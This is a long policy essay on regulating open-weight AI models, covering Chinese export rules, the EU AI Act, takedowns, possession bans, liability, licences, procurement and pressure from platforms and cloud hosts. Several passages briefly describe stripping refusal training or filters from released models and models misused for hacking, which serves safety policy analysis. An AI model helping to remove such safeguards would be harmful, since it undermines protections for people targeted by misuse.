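In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It didn't decide whether the export rules were lawful, and it said judges should also consider what the code can do.

Neither case settles whether weights are speech. The judges in *Bernstein* stressed that they were not ruling on all software. Programmers can read source code to learn what its author thinks, but nobody can do that with a trillion weights, so a court might see weights as closer to a machine than to an article. The government would probably also find it easier to defend a duty to test a model than a ban on publishing it.

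A Chinese company publishing from Beijing has no First Amendment rights, but Americans who want to download its model might claim a right to receive it. The Supreme Court recognised a similar right in 1965 for political mail from abroad.

### China's export rules

China already regulates generative AI services offered to its own public and holds the companies that provide them responsible for their training data and output. Those rules apply much less to publishing weights for the rest of the world. On October 16, 2026, the commerce and science ministries addressed such publishing in Announcement No. 48, which combines a binding registration rule with a draft list of controlled technologies.

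The registration rule took effect the same day. A Chinese company must register before it sells a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad or transfers control of it to a foreign owner. The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), explains that the rule covers exports already under way and the licensing of a model's weights. Registration is different from applying for an export licence, and is meant to tell the government what companies are exporting and to guard against possible risks.

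It is unclear from the announcement whether publishing weights counts as an export. ChinaTalk points out that the form has a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to open releases. A social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV then reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed the procedures for open-sourcing their models and authorising use abroad. The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026) describes this as approval, but the post mentions only completed procedures and gives no sign that officials examined the models' safety. Investors were still relieved, and MiniMax's shares rose almost 17% on October 23, according to World Journal's *中國兩大AI模型完成登記 開放海外授權*.

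The draft list would go further by requiring a licence to export the weights and other core technology of the most advanced models. It would cover a model if its training took at least 10^26 FLOP, if it has at least 2 trillion parameters, or if it ranks in the global top ten on certain measures. ChinaTalk counts four Chinese models above the parameter threshold, including Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max. A company could stay under that threshold by building a slightly smaller model. The top-ten test is broader and vaguer. Its measures include safety performance, so a developer could bring its model under the licensing rule by making it unusually safe.

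The commerce ministry says it would grant licences for open releases automatically, so companies could export almost as soon as they filed, according to ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). Technology that is already public would need no licence. ChinaTalk notes that this exemption gives companies a reason to publish large models before the rules become final. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro, which has about 2.8 trillion parameters, while the ministries were still taking comments, though it may have planned that date long before. Jincheng Tongda & Neal warn that companies can't rely on the simplified licensing process until the final rules take effect.

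The draft would treat hacking more strictly, banning exports of AI technology that generates malicious code and evades detection, if the technology meets certain thresholds and can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), by the law firm Akin, describes the automatic route as an option only for restricted technologies, not prohibited ones. If officials applied the ban to general-purpose models, developers would have to reduce their models' hacking ability before publishing, a stronger version of what Moonshot tried with K3.1 Pro. But the entry may be meant only for specialised attack tools. The draft would require a licence, rather than impose a ban, for AI-assisted discovery of software flaws, which defenders also need.

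None of these provisions covers whether a developer filtered its data or tested a tampered version of its model. According to ChinaTalk, the draft aims to protect Chinese intellectual property and state security. Officials would also see an application only when a company was ready to export, long after pretraining. Still, a ministry that can refuse licences could later attach conditions to them, and developers would then know the requirements before training.

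### Chinese guidance and proposals for tiers

China's main guidance on AI risk comes from TC260, a national standards committee. The second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2025, shows growing concern about the abuse of open-source models, according to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025). A third version followed in September 2026 (Concordia AI, *AI Safety in China*, 2026). The framework isn't legally binding, but Chinese regulators have drawn on the committee's standards before.

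Chinese scholars have proposed much stricter controls. At a Supreme People's Court roundtable in May 2026, Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested sorting technology into three tiers. Developers would only need to file paperwork for basic open-source technology, while frontier technology would have to pass a security assessment and would face export controls. Technology central to national security would, in principle, stay closed. Another scholar, Huang Li, wants a list of models whose weights nobody may publish, including any that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or find flaws in computer systems. Read literally, the category for finding computer flaws would cover most leading open-weight models.

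Cheung and Wang think Beijing is moving towards tiers of this kind. They note that by late July the CCTV-linked account was explaining the idea to ordinary readers, and that the commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on the most advanced models. The October draft partly fits their view, since it treats large models differently from small ones, but its automatic licences are far from a real security assessment. China's legislature has put AI on its work plan for 2025 and 2026 but has not published an official draft law, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*.

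Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that Beijing could stop a release but has so far judged the risks acceptable. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will change that judgment, because the government already watches the internet closely and the largest models need very expensive hardware. A cyberattack on Chinese systems, or proof that a model had helped someone create a pathogen, seems more likely to change it. Officials may also expect American companies, whose models are more advanced, to run into new dangers first, giving China time to react.

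If that happens, Webster points out, Beijing could require developers to keep dangerous information out of their training data instead of banning open releases. China's rules for hosted services already cover training data, so this would extend an existing approach.

### How the rules compare

| Measure | Legal force | Who it covers | What it could require | Penalty | What a developer abroad can ignore |
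|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | Binding, enforceable since August 2026 | Models above 10^25 FLOP, or designated by the Commission, that reach the EU market | Testing, plus safeguards that match the risk | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and restricted access | Nothing on paper, but fines may be hard to collect from a company with no EU business |
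| California's SB 53 | Binding since January 2026 | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP | Public safety plans and reports | Up to $1 million per violation | Everything, if its models are below the threshold |
| US federal testing programme | Voluntary | Advanced closed models, reportedly | Government testing | None stated, though companies fear export controls | Everything, for open-weight models |
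| China's interim registration | Binding since October 2026 | Companies exporting listed technology from China | Registration | Whatever existing trade law provides | Everything, unless it exports from China |
| China's draft export list | Proposed | Models with at least 10^26 FLOP, 2 trillion parameters or a top-ten ranking | A licence, automatic for open releases | Refusal of a licence, plus penalties under trade law | Everything, unless it exports from China |
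| China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | Guidance | AI developers in China | Nothing enforceable | None | Everything |
| Tiered control in China | Scholars' proposals | Frontier and security-sensitive models | A security assessment, or no open release | Not specified | Everything, unless it exports from China |

China has the most direct power over the leading open-weight developers, but its export rules don't require them to adopt safeguards. The EU does require safeguards, but it has less power over these companies. A Chinese start-up that wants European customers has a reason to comply, while one that earns its money elsewhere might risk a €15 million fine that it expects never to pay.

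### The argument over mandates

Supporters of open release argue that restrictions would hurt competition, because start-ups and other businesses can adapt an open model to their own needs without asking a larger rival for permission. MacCarthy agrees, and calls a ban on open models "a terrible idea", but thinks their developers should still have to reduce the risks to an acceptable level. *Deep Ignorance* found that data filtering took very little computing and hardly affected general ability, so a developer could meet a filtering requirement and still publish a useful model.

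Critics also doubt that a mandate would achieve much, since people can strip the safeguards from an open model, sometimes within minutes. MacCarthy replies that people can get around the safeguards of closed models too, by fine-tuning them or training another model on their outputs. That is true, but a closed developer can watch for such attempts and cut off the customer. A better reply is that the objection applies mainly to refusal training, and much less to data filtering or adversarial fine-tuning tests, so a law that set refusal rates would target the wrong safeguard.

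Other critics say that no country can enforce such rules alone. The reporter Tony Peng argues that weights spread worldwide within minutes of publication, so an American ban would stop only law-abiding companies and researchers. MacCarthy compares this to the claim that gun laws disarm only the law-abiding, and points out that most people get their models from hosting platforms and cloud companies subject to US law. This reply addresses bans on models that have already been released. Enforcing a requirement before release depends on which government has authority over the developer, and many of the most capable open-weight models come from China.

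This creates a problem for any government that acts first. If the EU enforced its duties strictly against Mistral, Google and Amazon but not against Chinese developers, the companies that complied would bear the cost of compliance, while people determined to misuse a model downloaded one from a developer that hadn't complied. MacCarthy proposes making compliance a condition of access to the US market for all models, including foreign ones. That would give Chinese developers with American customers a reason to adopt safeguards, but it would have little influence on a developer that gives its weights away and earns its money in China.

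Some people at the Chinese companies doubt that the danger justifies new rules. A senior engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that publishing the largest models changes little, because few people have the computing power to run them at a scale that would threaten China's security. The United States has that power, but it already has better models. This argument is reasonable for attacks on China by other states, but weaker for biological weapons, because a small group might need only a few good answers and could get them from a single rented copy of the model.

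The EU's existing law partly answers both sides. It lets developers publish their weights, makes them responsible for showing that the risks are under control, and leaves them free to choose a better safeguard when one appears. But a developer may choose a weak safeguard, and the AI Office may not discover this until the weights are public.

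## What can the law do after weights are released?

A court can order a developer to stop distributing a model, a platform to take it down or a business to stop using it, but it can't change or delete the copies on other people's machines. Downloaded weights have no link to their developer, unlike a phone app, which can connect to its maker's servers so that the maker can update it or switch it off. Amazon used this kind of control in July 2009, when it remotely deleted George Orwell's *1984* from customers' Kindles because the company selling the e-book didn't own the rights.

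After release, then, the law works mainly on companies that operate in the open, and on what the developer publishes next.

### Following one model

Suppose a start-up in Beijing publishes a capable open-weight model on Hugging Face, and a month later the European Commission concludes that the model gives dangerous help to hackers. By then copies have spread well beyond the start-up's own page.

| What happens to the model | Whom the law can usually reach | Whom it usually misses |
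|---|---|---|
| The start-up uploads it | The start-up, if it has staff, assets or customers in the EU | A start-up with none of these |
| Other people copy it to new sites within hours | Hosting platforms with known operators | People who share files directly with one another |
| People run it privately | A cloud company that rents out chips, once someone identifies the customer | Anyone with their own hardware |
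| Someone removes its refusals | A company that sells the result | An anonymous hobbyist |
| Someone reposts the altered model under another name | The platform, once it knows what the file is | The uploader, if nobody can identify them |
| A business builds a product on it | The business | A business that hides which model it uses |
| Someone uses it in a country with no relevant rule | Citizens of countries whose laws follow them abroad | Almost everyone else |

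The EU's AI Act formally applies to most of these people. Article 2, which the Emerging Technology Observatory reproduces, covers companies outside the EU if someone uses their AI system's output inside it. But to enforce it, an investigator has to find out who is running the model and then get help from a government with jurisdiction over them.

Enforcement is a little easier for the largest models. Few people own enough chips to run a model like Kimi K3, so most people who want to run one have to rent chips. A court can order the rental company to hand over records or cut off a customer. However, the company may not know which model a customer is running, so someone has to identify the customer first.

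### Withdrawal and recall

Under *Article 93* of the AI Act, the Commission can ask the start-up to restrict the model's distribution, withdraw it or recall it, but it is unlikely to start with such a request. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the AI Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and use its formal powers if those fail. If the start-up promises during formal talks to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that promise legally binding and close the case.

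It isn't clear what recalling weights would involve. *Article 3* defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems, meaning working products, and doesn't mention models in those definitions. Withdrawing a system means stopping it from reaching the market. The start-up could do the equivalent by deleting its Hugging Face page and closing its hosted service. Recalling a system means getting it back from its "deployers", taking it out of service or disabling it. The start-up could write to the customers it knows about, but it has no list of everyone who has a copy. A person who runs the model at home for private purposes doesn't count as a deployer.

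Withdrawing a model removes its official source and warns businesses that a regulator considers it dangerous. Casper and colleagues note that ending service to a model can make it much less accessible.

### Takedown from platforms

The Commission could next turn to the sites that host copies. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a hosting company isn't liable for an illegal file that a user uploads unless it knows about the file and fails to act quickly. American copyright law has a similar notice system. Large platforms usually comply because they have a lot to lose.

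A takedown works only if the file is illegal and someone finds each copy. Exact copies are easy to find, because a computer can reduce a file to a short fingerprint and look for matches. But changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, so a fine-tuned or compressed version under a new name won't match. Takedowns are harder still on file-sharing systems such as BitTorrent, where users pass pieces of the file directly to one another and there is no host to notify.

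Models have remained available after being removed from Hugging Face. In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher and YouTuber, published GPT-4chan, a language model trained on posts from a notoriously abusive message board. Hugging Face disabled downloads within days, but people could still get the model by BitTorrent. In August 2024 the American company Runway deleted its Hugging Face page for Stable Diffusion 1.5, a widely used image model, without giving a reason. Other users' copies stayed online, including on Hugging Face. No court ordered either removal, but a court order requiring the same removals would also have left other copies available.

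### Making a model illegal to possess

A government can also act against the people who have copies, as the United Kingdom has chosen to do for image models modified to make synthetic child sexual abuse material. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making this material. According to the UK government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), offenders train ordinary image models further on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child, and some sell the results. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds such material and gets it removed, found a web page linking to modified models that imitated 128 named victims.

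The UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it a crime to make, possess or supply a "CSA image-generator", a thing made or adapted for creating child sexual abuse images. Previously, only the images themselves were illegal. "Thing" includes electronic information, so the offence covers model weights. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. British citizens and companies can't avoid the law by moving abroad, because it also applies to what they do there.

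The law targets those who adapt the model and those who keep or pass on the result. The factsheet says explicitly that the offence does not cover developers of general-purpose models. A platform is also protected if it didn't know what a user had uploaded and removes the file promptly once it finds out.

A ban on possession comes closer than any other available power to getting private copies deleted, because it gives their owners a strong reason to delete them. Under a ban, police don't have to prove what a suspect made with such a model, but they still have to find it on the suspect's computer. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* also lets courts order the deletion of intimate images shared without consent, according to a government summary. A court has to know who holds an image before it can order its deletion.

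There is no evidence yet on how well the offence works. The Act became law on April 29, 2026, but only some of its provisions took effect in June, according to the law firm DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). In late August, the official text of the section on *Child sexual abuse image-generators* still listed it as not in force. A separate offence in the Act covers making or supplying tools that fake intimate images, and the Home Office (2026) issued guidance to police on that offence in October.

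Other countries may not be able to follow. *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive In Britain* (Gullon-Scott, 2026) describes a divide between American and British law. In February 2025, for example, a federal judge in Wisconsin dismissed a charge of possessing obscene AI-generated images of children. The judge relied on a 1969 Supreme Court decision that protects the private possession of obscene material at home, but let charges of producing and distributing the images go ahead. Prosecutors appealed the dismissal.

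A possession ban would also be much harder to justify for the start-up's model. Only investigators and testers have a good reason to own a model built to produce child abuse images, but a language model that is good at hacking has many honest users, including people who defend networks. A ban would criminalize people who had downloaded it legally the month before.

### The EU's ban on nudification tools

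The EU has banned the supply and professional use of AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of real people without their consent. Companies have not been allowed to put such systems on the EU market since December 2, 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports penalties of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

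Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the ban covers tools designed for abuse and also applies to a general image generator if people can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from it and the provider hasn't taken reasonable precautions. The regulation's preamble lists data cleaning, refusal training and output filters as possible precautions, and says they should withstand foreseeable attempts to get around them "without significant technical modification".

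That phrase matters a great deal for open-weight developers. Users of the original Stable Diffusion could switch off its safety filter by editing a line or so of code. A regulator would probably not consider that change significant, but probably would consider retraining a model on thousands of new images significant. On that reading, a developer that relies on a removable filter takes a legal risk, while one that kept explicit images out of its training data has a much better defence. The Commission is taking comments on its draft guidelines until January 8, 2027.

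The preamble also makes allowance for developers who can't repair what they have released. When people get around a system's safeguards, its provider must take reasonable corrective measures, taking into account its distribution methods, "such as open-source releases".

The AI Act's rules for users don't cover people acting privately, though national criminal law may still apply to them. The Act's supply rules may also not cover someone who posts an altered model for free and not as part of a business, because they apply to supply "in the course of a commercial activity".

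A hosted service is much easier to fix than a model whose weights have been released, because a change to the service affects everyone who uses it. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that the Grok chatbot on X produced about three million sexualised images between December 29, 2025 and January 8, 2026, according to 444's *Mától tilos a meztelenítő AI-appok használata* (2026). X announced restrictions in January.

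Meanwhile, the problem has been growing. Pandey (2026) reports in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* that the IWF found 6,310 AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. These counts depend partly on where its analysts look. In *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*, the IWF suggests that the spread of open-source video models may have contributed to an earlier rise in abuse videos. The 2026 figures cover a period before the EU ban applied, so they provide a baseline for judging its effect later.

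### Liability for harm

Someone harmed by the start-up's model could sue. New EU product liability rules, which apply to products put on the market after December 9, 2026, treat software as a product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. Someone who substantially modifies a product can be held liable as if they had made it.

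The rules exempt free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A start-up that gives its model away to attract paying customers may not qualify, and a company that builds a free model into a product it sells is responsible for the product. Only individuals can claim compensation, so a company that lost money in a cyberattack would have to rely on other laws.

Proof is the harder problem. A victim of hacking may never learn who attacked them, let alone which model the attacker ran on a private machine. The start-up could also argue that the attacker had removed its safeguards, or would otherwise have used another model. Lawsuits are much more promising when a business offers the model under its own name. If its chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, for example, the user knows whom to sue, and there may be a record of the conversation.

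Courts award damages after the harm has happened, but damages can still make a business stop offering a model. They also give the developer and its insurers a reason to be more careful with its next model.

### Licence terms

Developers can forbid harmful uses in their licences, but most don't. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Of these, 61.4% had permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0, and only 21.2% came with an acceptable-use policy.

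Even a written policy may not bind anyone. American courts often won't enforce terms that are only available through a link and that the user never agreed to. A permissive licence can also contradict the policy. Alibaba has a usage policy for Qwen, but Chae and colleagues found that the models' pages and licences don't refer to it, and the licences broadly permit use of the models.

Copyright may not protect model weights at all, because it normally covers what a human author creates, and an automated training process sets the weights. If courts decide that weights have no copyright, licences will lose much of their legal basis, and so will copyright notices asking platforms to remove copies. Companies still use such notices. After someone leaked Meta's first LLaMA model in March 2023, Meta used one to get GitHub to take down a tool for downloading it, but the leaked files kept circulating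 through BitTorrent.

Developers also can't see most violations. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points to allegations that Chinese military researchers used Meta's models even though the licence prohibited it. Meta had no practical way to stop them. A licence has more force against large companies with lawyers and reputations to protect, but they are the users least likely to be planning an attack.

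### Earlier files that courts tried to withdraw

Courts have tried before to stop software from spreading after its release. In October 1999 a group that included Jon Lech Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, released DeCSS, a small program that decrypted DVDs. Film studios sued the hacker magazine *2600*, and in January 2000 a federal judge in New York ordered it to take the program down. The magazine complied but linked to other sites that had it. In August the judge banned the links as well, and an appeals court upheld the order in 2001.

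The magazine had argued that the order was pointless because DeCSS was already all over the internet. The judge replied that if this were a good defence, anyone facing such an order would encourage other people to post copies. But in a related case in 2004, where the DVD industry had tried to protect its encryption as a trade secret, a California appeals court found that the secret had spread too widely for an order against one person to protect it. Norwegian courts acquitted Johansen twice.

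The studios did better against businesses. In February 2004 a court ordered 321 Studios, which sold DVD-copying software, to stop selling it, and the company closed that August. Free programs that did the same thing remained easy to get. The industry made its main fix in its next format, Blu-ray. Its encryption lets the industry cancel a leaked key for newly made discs, but anyone with that key can still unlock discs made earlier.

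The story of 3D-printed guns is similar. In May 2013 the American group Defense Distributed posted files for the Liberator, a mostly plastic pistol. Within days the State Department told it to remove them, because posting them might count as exporting arms without a licence. People had already downloaded the files about 100,000 times, and copies soon appeared on file-sharing sites. In 2018 the government agreed to let the group publish, and several states went to court to stop it. Under rules that took full effect in 2021, posting ready-to-print gun files online requires a licence from the Commerce Department. This restrains an identifiable group with something to lose, but the 2013 files are still in circulation.

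### How much friction helps

Robert Lasnik, the federal judge who blocked the 2018 release of 3D-printed gun files, didn't think his order was useless just because copies were already online. He reasoned that posting the files on a prominent website could do harm even if a determined person could already find them through BitTorrent.

The market for nudification tools provides good evidence for this. Open-weight image models let anyone with some skill and a decent graphics card make fake nudes at home. Yet 181 nudification websites together drew an average of more than 40 million unique visitors a month between December 2025 and March 2026, according to Institute for Strategic Dialogue research cited by 444. Ziare.com's *Regulamentul UE privind inteligența artificială interzice aplicațiile de „nudificare” neconsensuală* reports that the Commission says app stores are often the main route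 to such apps. Closing the sites and removing the apps would stop many people who would never install a model themselves.

On the first day of the EU's ban on sexualized deepfakes, the European Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about nudification apps. Nine of the ten most popular nudification sites in the EU were still accessible that day, according to a German think tank cited in UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*. Austria, Belgium and Croatia hadn't yet appointed a regulator. One day is far too short to test the ban, but a ban makes these tools harder to access only if somebody enforces it.

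Making released models harder to get does more against common harms than against rare, severe ones. If a takedown deters nine out of ten people who would have made fake nudes of a classmate, it prevents most of the damage. But the few people willing to spend months working on a biological weapon won't give up just because a model is removed from Hugging Face.

A withdrawal order also works well on businesses. A bank or hospital that learns the Commission has ordered a model's withdrawal will almost certainly stop using the model, because it has its own regulators, auditors and insurers. The start-up could lose its European customers even if it never pays a fine, and to win them back it would have to satisfy the Commission about its next model.

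A developer under a legal order could add a new safeguard to its next model, but users could keep using the version they already have. Stability AI, one of the companies behind Stable Diffusion, filtered explicit images out of the training data for version 2.0, released in November 2022. Many users disliked the result and stayed with version 1.5.

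## Can customers, hosting platforms and chip suppliers push developers to adopt a safeguard?

Large buyers, hosting platforms and chip suppliers could push developers to adopt a safeguard by requiring it in exchange for something the developer wants. That works only if the developer would lose more by refusing than by complying, and if someone can check that it has complied. Customers have influenced a developer's safeguards before, though in that case they wanted less filtering. Many users of Stable Diffusion 2.0 complained about its filtered training data, and Stability AI loosened the filter in version 2.1, which it released two weeks later.

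### Large companies

In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) published an investigation of three American companies that use Chinese open-weight models: Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that all three choose models for performance, cost, speed and flexibility. Through a paid service, American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones. None of the companies' criteria concerns what other people could do with the same weights.

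DoorDash treats models' inputs and outputs as untrusted, confirms that nobody has altered the model files, and surrounds the models with overlapping guardrails. These measures protect DoorDash from a faulty or malicious model, but not the people a hacker might attack with another copy of it. The House report describes a series of breaches at South Korean banks in September and October 2026 in which, according to public reports, the attacker used a hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Choosing a different AI supplier would not have protected the banks.

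Even a company that cared about misuse would have little leverage over a developer. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen models to help handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and to summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls. But Airbnb and DoorDash both said they had no commercial agreements with Chinese developers and had paid them nothing, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). If Airbnb dropped Qwen, Alibaba would lose a well-known user but no licence fees. Switching can also be slow. DoorDash estimated it would need six months to replace one Chinese model embedded in a larger system.

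Political pressure on buyers seems to have had some effect. Anysphere built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, but told the committees it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. There may have been a commercial motive, since Anysphere's new owner, SpaceX, also develops the competing Grok models. Moonshot can't win this customer back by filtering its training data, because that would address neither the geopolitical concern nor the commercial one.

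### Government contracts

Governments have more influence as buyers because they can set the same condition for thousands of suppliers at once. Sharma (2026) points out in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that every restriction Congress has enacted on Chinese models works through the government's own purchasing, and that a ban on downloads might be unlawful. The annual defence bill of December 2025 ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days. In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security gave civilian agencies a similar order.

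The two committees' Republican chairmen want to go further and ban all Chinese-developed models from federal systems and federal contract work, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. They would also remove the models from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure and stop organisations from spending federal cybersecurity grants on them.

A ban based on country of origin gives nobody a reason to adopt a safeguard. The government could instead let contractors use any open-weight model that passes a published test of what the model can do after someone tampers with it.

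| Developer | Under a ban by origin | Under a test |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese, with an effective safeguard | Excluded | Allowed |
| Chinese, without one | Excluded | Excluded |
| American, with an effective safeguard | Allowed | Allowed |
| American, without one | Allowed | Excluded |

Under the test, both the Chinese and the American developer can gain a customer by improving their models, whereas the ban gives developers the same result whatever they do.

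The chairmen have other reasons for wanting a ban. They worry that American companies will come to depend on Chinese suppliers, and that a model may have hidden flaws that ordinary evaluations miss. A test of dangerous abilities would not address either concern. But a government could keep Chinese models out of its most sensitive systems for those reasons and still require a safety test everywhere else. Sharma favours a similar approach, with restrictions on government purchases and inspections of both open and closed models.

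In the United States, CAISI could run the tests. It published five reports on Chinese open-weight models between January 2025 and August 2026, according to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026). One DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them. Because refusals are easy to remove, a purchasing rule should instead require testing each model after its refusals have been trained away.

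Making contracts depend on evidence about a model has some precedent. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies that buy language models to obtain documents from the seller, such as a model card and an acceptable-use policy. The rule was meant to prevent political bias and applied to sellers from any country. An agency could ask for the results of an adversarial fine-tuning test in the same way.

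The Trump administration has also considered making companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. According to CNA's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, officials hoped to discourage such use without new restrictions. This would again pressure Chinese developers regardless of their safeguards. If companies instead had to disclose a model's safety test results, those using an untested American model would be embarrassed too.

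A purchasing test would probably influence Amazon, Google, Nvidia and Mistral first, because they sell to Western governments or to companies that do. Moonshot and Z.ai might expect the US government to exclude them even if they passed. Contractors could get around the rule by using an approved model for government work and another for everything else. They could also break it unknowingly by using a derivative model without knowing which model it was built from.

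### Insurers

Insurers have made companies adopt security measures before. When ransomware claims rose around 2020, many cyber insurers began to demand multi-factor authentication, which requires users to confirm a login in a second way. Companies that refused could face higher premiums or lose their cover. An insurer could charge a business less for using a tested AI model, and the business would then ask its cloud company or the developer for the test results.

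Insurers are divided on whether to cover AI. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that launched publicly in 2025, combines insurance with audits against its own standard for AI agents.

An insurer mainly cares about claims against its own customer. If a hospital's chatbot gives a patient dangerous advice, the hospital's insurer may have to pay, so it has good reason to demand a model that behaves well by default. But it pays nothing if someone on another continent uses the same weights to develop a pathogen. Insurance for the developer would address such harms more directly, but victims have trouble proving which model an attacker used, so insurers may not expect many successful claims.

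### Hosting platforms

Hugging Face scans uploaded files for malware, leaked passwords and file formats that can run hidden code. These scans protect the person who downloads the model, but they don't check whether the model could help that person attack somebody else. Hugging Face also lets developers "gate" a model, so that people must share their contact details or accept terms before downloading it.

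Developers on Hugging Face describe their models on a page called a model card. The standard template has sections for risks and limitations, but Chae and colleagues note that filling them in is optional. Of the 500 most-downloaded models, 99.6% had a card and 75.2% had fields specifically about safety. Many of the safety sections gave only general warnings, for example that the model might produce harmful content, and described no tests.

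Chae and colleagues found that a model's downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how many safety-related terms its model card contained. The developer mattered more, with Meta and Google using more of these terms and Qwen fewer. Counting terms is a crude way to judge a model card, but the result suggests that users aren't choosing models by their safety documentation.

Chae and colleagues propose a standard safety card that states which models a new model was built from, how its developer trained it to be safe, and what safety tests found. If Hugging Face required such a card, including the results of an adversarial fine-tuning test, before anyone could publish a large new model, a developer such as Moonshot would have to run the test before uploading its weights. Other researchers could then download the model, repeat the test and expose a false result, so the platform wouldn't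 need to judge each report itself.

Hugging Face could easily check that a report existed, but not that the developer had tried hard to find dangerous abilities. The requirement would also come too late to change the pretraining data of a finished model. A developer might filter the pretraining data for its next model if it expected to have to publish an embarrassing result, but embarrassment would be the only pressure unless the platform also refused models that did badly.

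The platform would also have to limit the rule to a manageable number of models. Hugging Face hosts more than two million, most of them small or derived from others. It could require full reports only for large models trained from scratch, and let the maker of a derivative link to the original report and list any changes. Someone who removed a model's refusals could still lie about the change or publish the modified model elsewhere.

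### Would developers move elsewhere?

Pressure on a hosting platform can change its rules without making the banned models unavailable, because users can easily move them to another site. In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, the image-model platform Civitai banned models made to imitate real people. Users saved copies, and within about two months more than 5,000 of the banned models were on Hugging Face, which had different rules.

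A company like Moonshot has more to lose by leaving Hugging Face than an anonymous hobbyist does, because many programming tools download models from the site by default and foreign customers look there first. Such a company would probably accept a few days of paperwork to keep that audience. It would be more likely to leave if Hugging Face rejected its best model, especially if a rival site accepted it.

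Alibaba runs ModelScope, a rival to Hugging Face. Hugging Face has been inaccessible from mainland China since 2023, so Chinese developers often publish on both. If only Hugging Face required a safeguard, they could still release their models on ModelScope. ModelScope could adopt the same requirement, but Alibaba would then be setting rules for its own Qwen models and for those of its competitors. An outside body could define the test for meeting the requirement so that neither platform had to.

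### Cloud companies and the Kimi K3 licence

Cloud companies are better placed to influence the developers of the largest models, because few customers can run those models themselves. Amazon and Microsoft offer catalogues of models hosted on their own servers, and specialists such as Together AI and Fireworks run open-weight models for a fee. Any of these hosts could refuse to list a model until its developer provides test results.

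So far, a cloud company has been able to make its own copy of a model safer instead of asking the developer to do it. When Microsoft added DeepSeek's R1 to its catalogue in January 2025, it said the model had passed safety evaluations and security reviews, and offered a content filter to run alongside R1. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, later told US senators that the company had changed the model to remove harmful side effects. This benefited Microsoft's customers but didn't change the weights on Hugging Face. To influence the developer, a cloud company has to ask for a change to the published model.

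A strict host can also lose business to a lax one. Customers of OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different models and hosts, can change models or hosts with very little work. In August 2026, open-weight models, most of them Chinese, handled 60% of the tokens that Americans requested through it. OpenRouter is only part of the market, and Uren notes that its figures exclude companies running models on their own machines.

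Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 gives large cloud companies a chance to bargain. As with K3.1 Pro, companies that sell access to the model and earn more than $20 million a year need a separate agreement with Moonshot. According to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*, the requirement doesn't cover internal use, customer-service chatbots or AI features inside another product.

Moonshot wrote these terms to make money, but they also mean that large hosts have to negotiate with it. A host could agree to pay only if Moonshot published the results of an adversarial fine-tuning test, or filtered the pretraining data of its next model. If several of the largest hosts made the same demand, refusing could cost Moonshot a lot of revenue. Hosts can't bargain with DeepSeek this way, because its MIT licence lets them sell its models without permission or payment.

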